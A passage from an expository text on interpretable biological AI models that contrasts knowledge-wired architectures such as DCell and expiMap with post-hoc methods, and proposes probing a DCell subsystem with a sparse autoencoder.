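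Recent reviews disagree on which approach to favour. *Foundation models in omics research*, a survey of large networks trained on broad collections of molecular data, says that methods applied after training provide some insight, but argues that the future lies in building biological knowledge into the design, which it expects to keep predictions consistent with established biology. Wiring alone can't ensure that, since a network wired from Reactome can still learn weights that contradict what is known about a pathway. *Challenges in AI-driven Biomedical Multimodal Data Fusion and Analysis* warns that building in knowledge introduces bias through the designers' choices and restricts what researchers can learn from the model, and that some types of data have few curated networks to build on. As an example, it describes expiMap, a model of single-cell data that uses gene groups from databases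 but can also infer new ones.

Researchers could also combine the two approaches by training a sparse autoencoder on the states of one named subsystem in DCell. The wiring would limit which genes the features can depend on, and the autoencoder could help separate the signals in the units. For the complex of ten genes, finding ten features that each respond to one missing gene would suggest that the units copy their inputs, although with so few distinct inputs the autoencoder could easily produce such features by memorisation. A feature that responds equally to the loss of any essential member would be a better candidate for the complex's label than the 20 units as a whole, and researchers could test it by swapping that feature alone.
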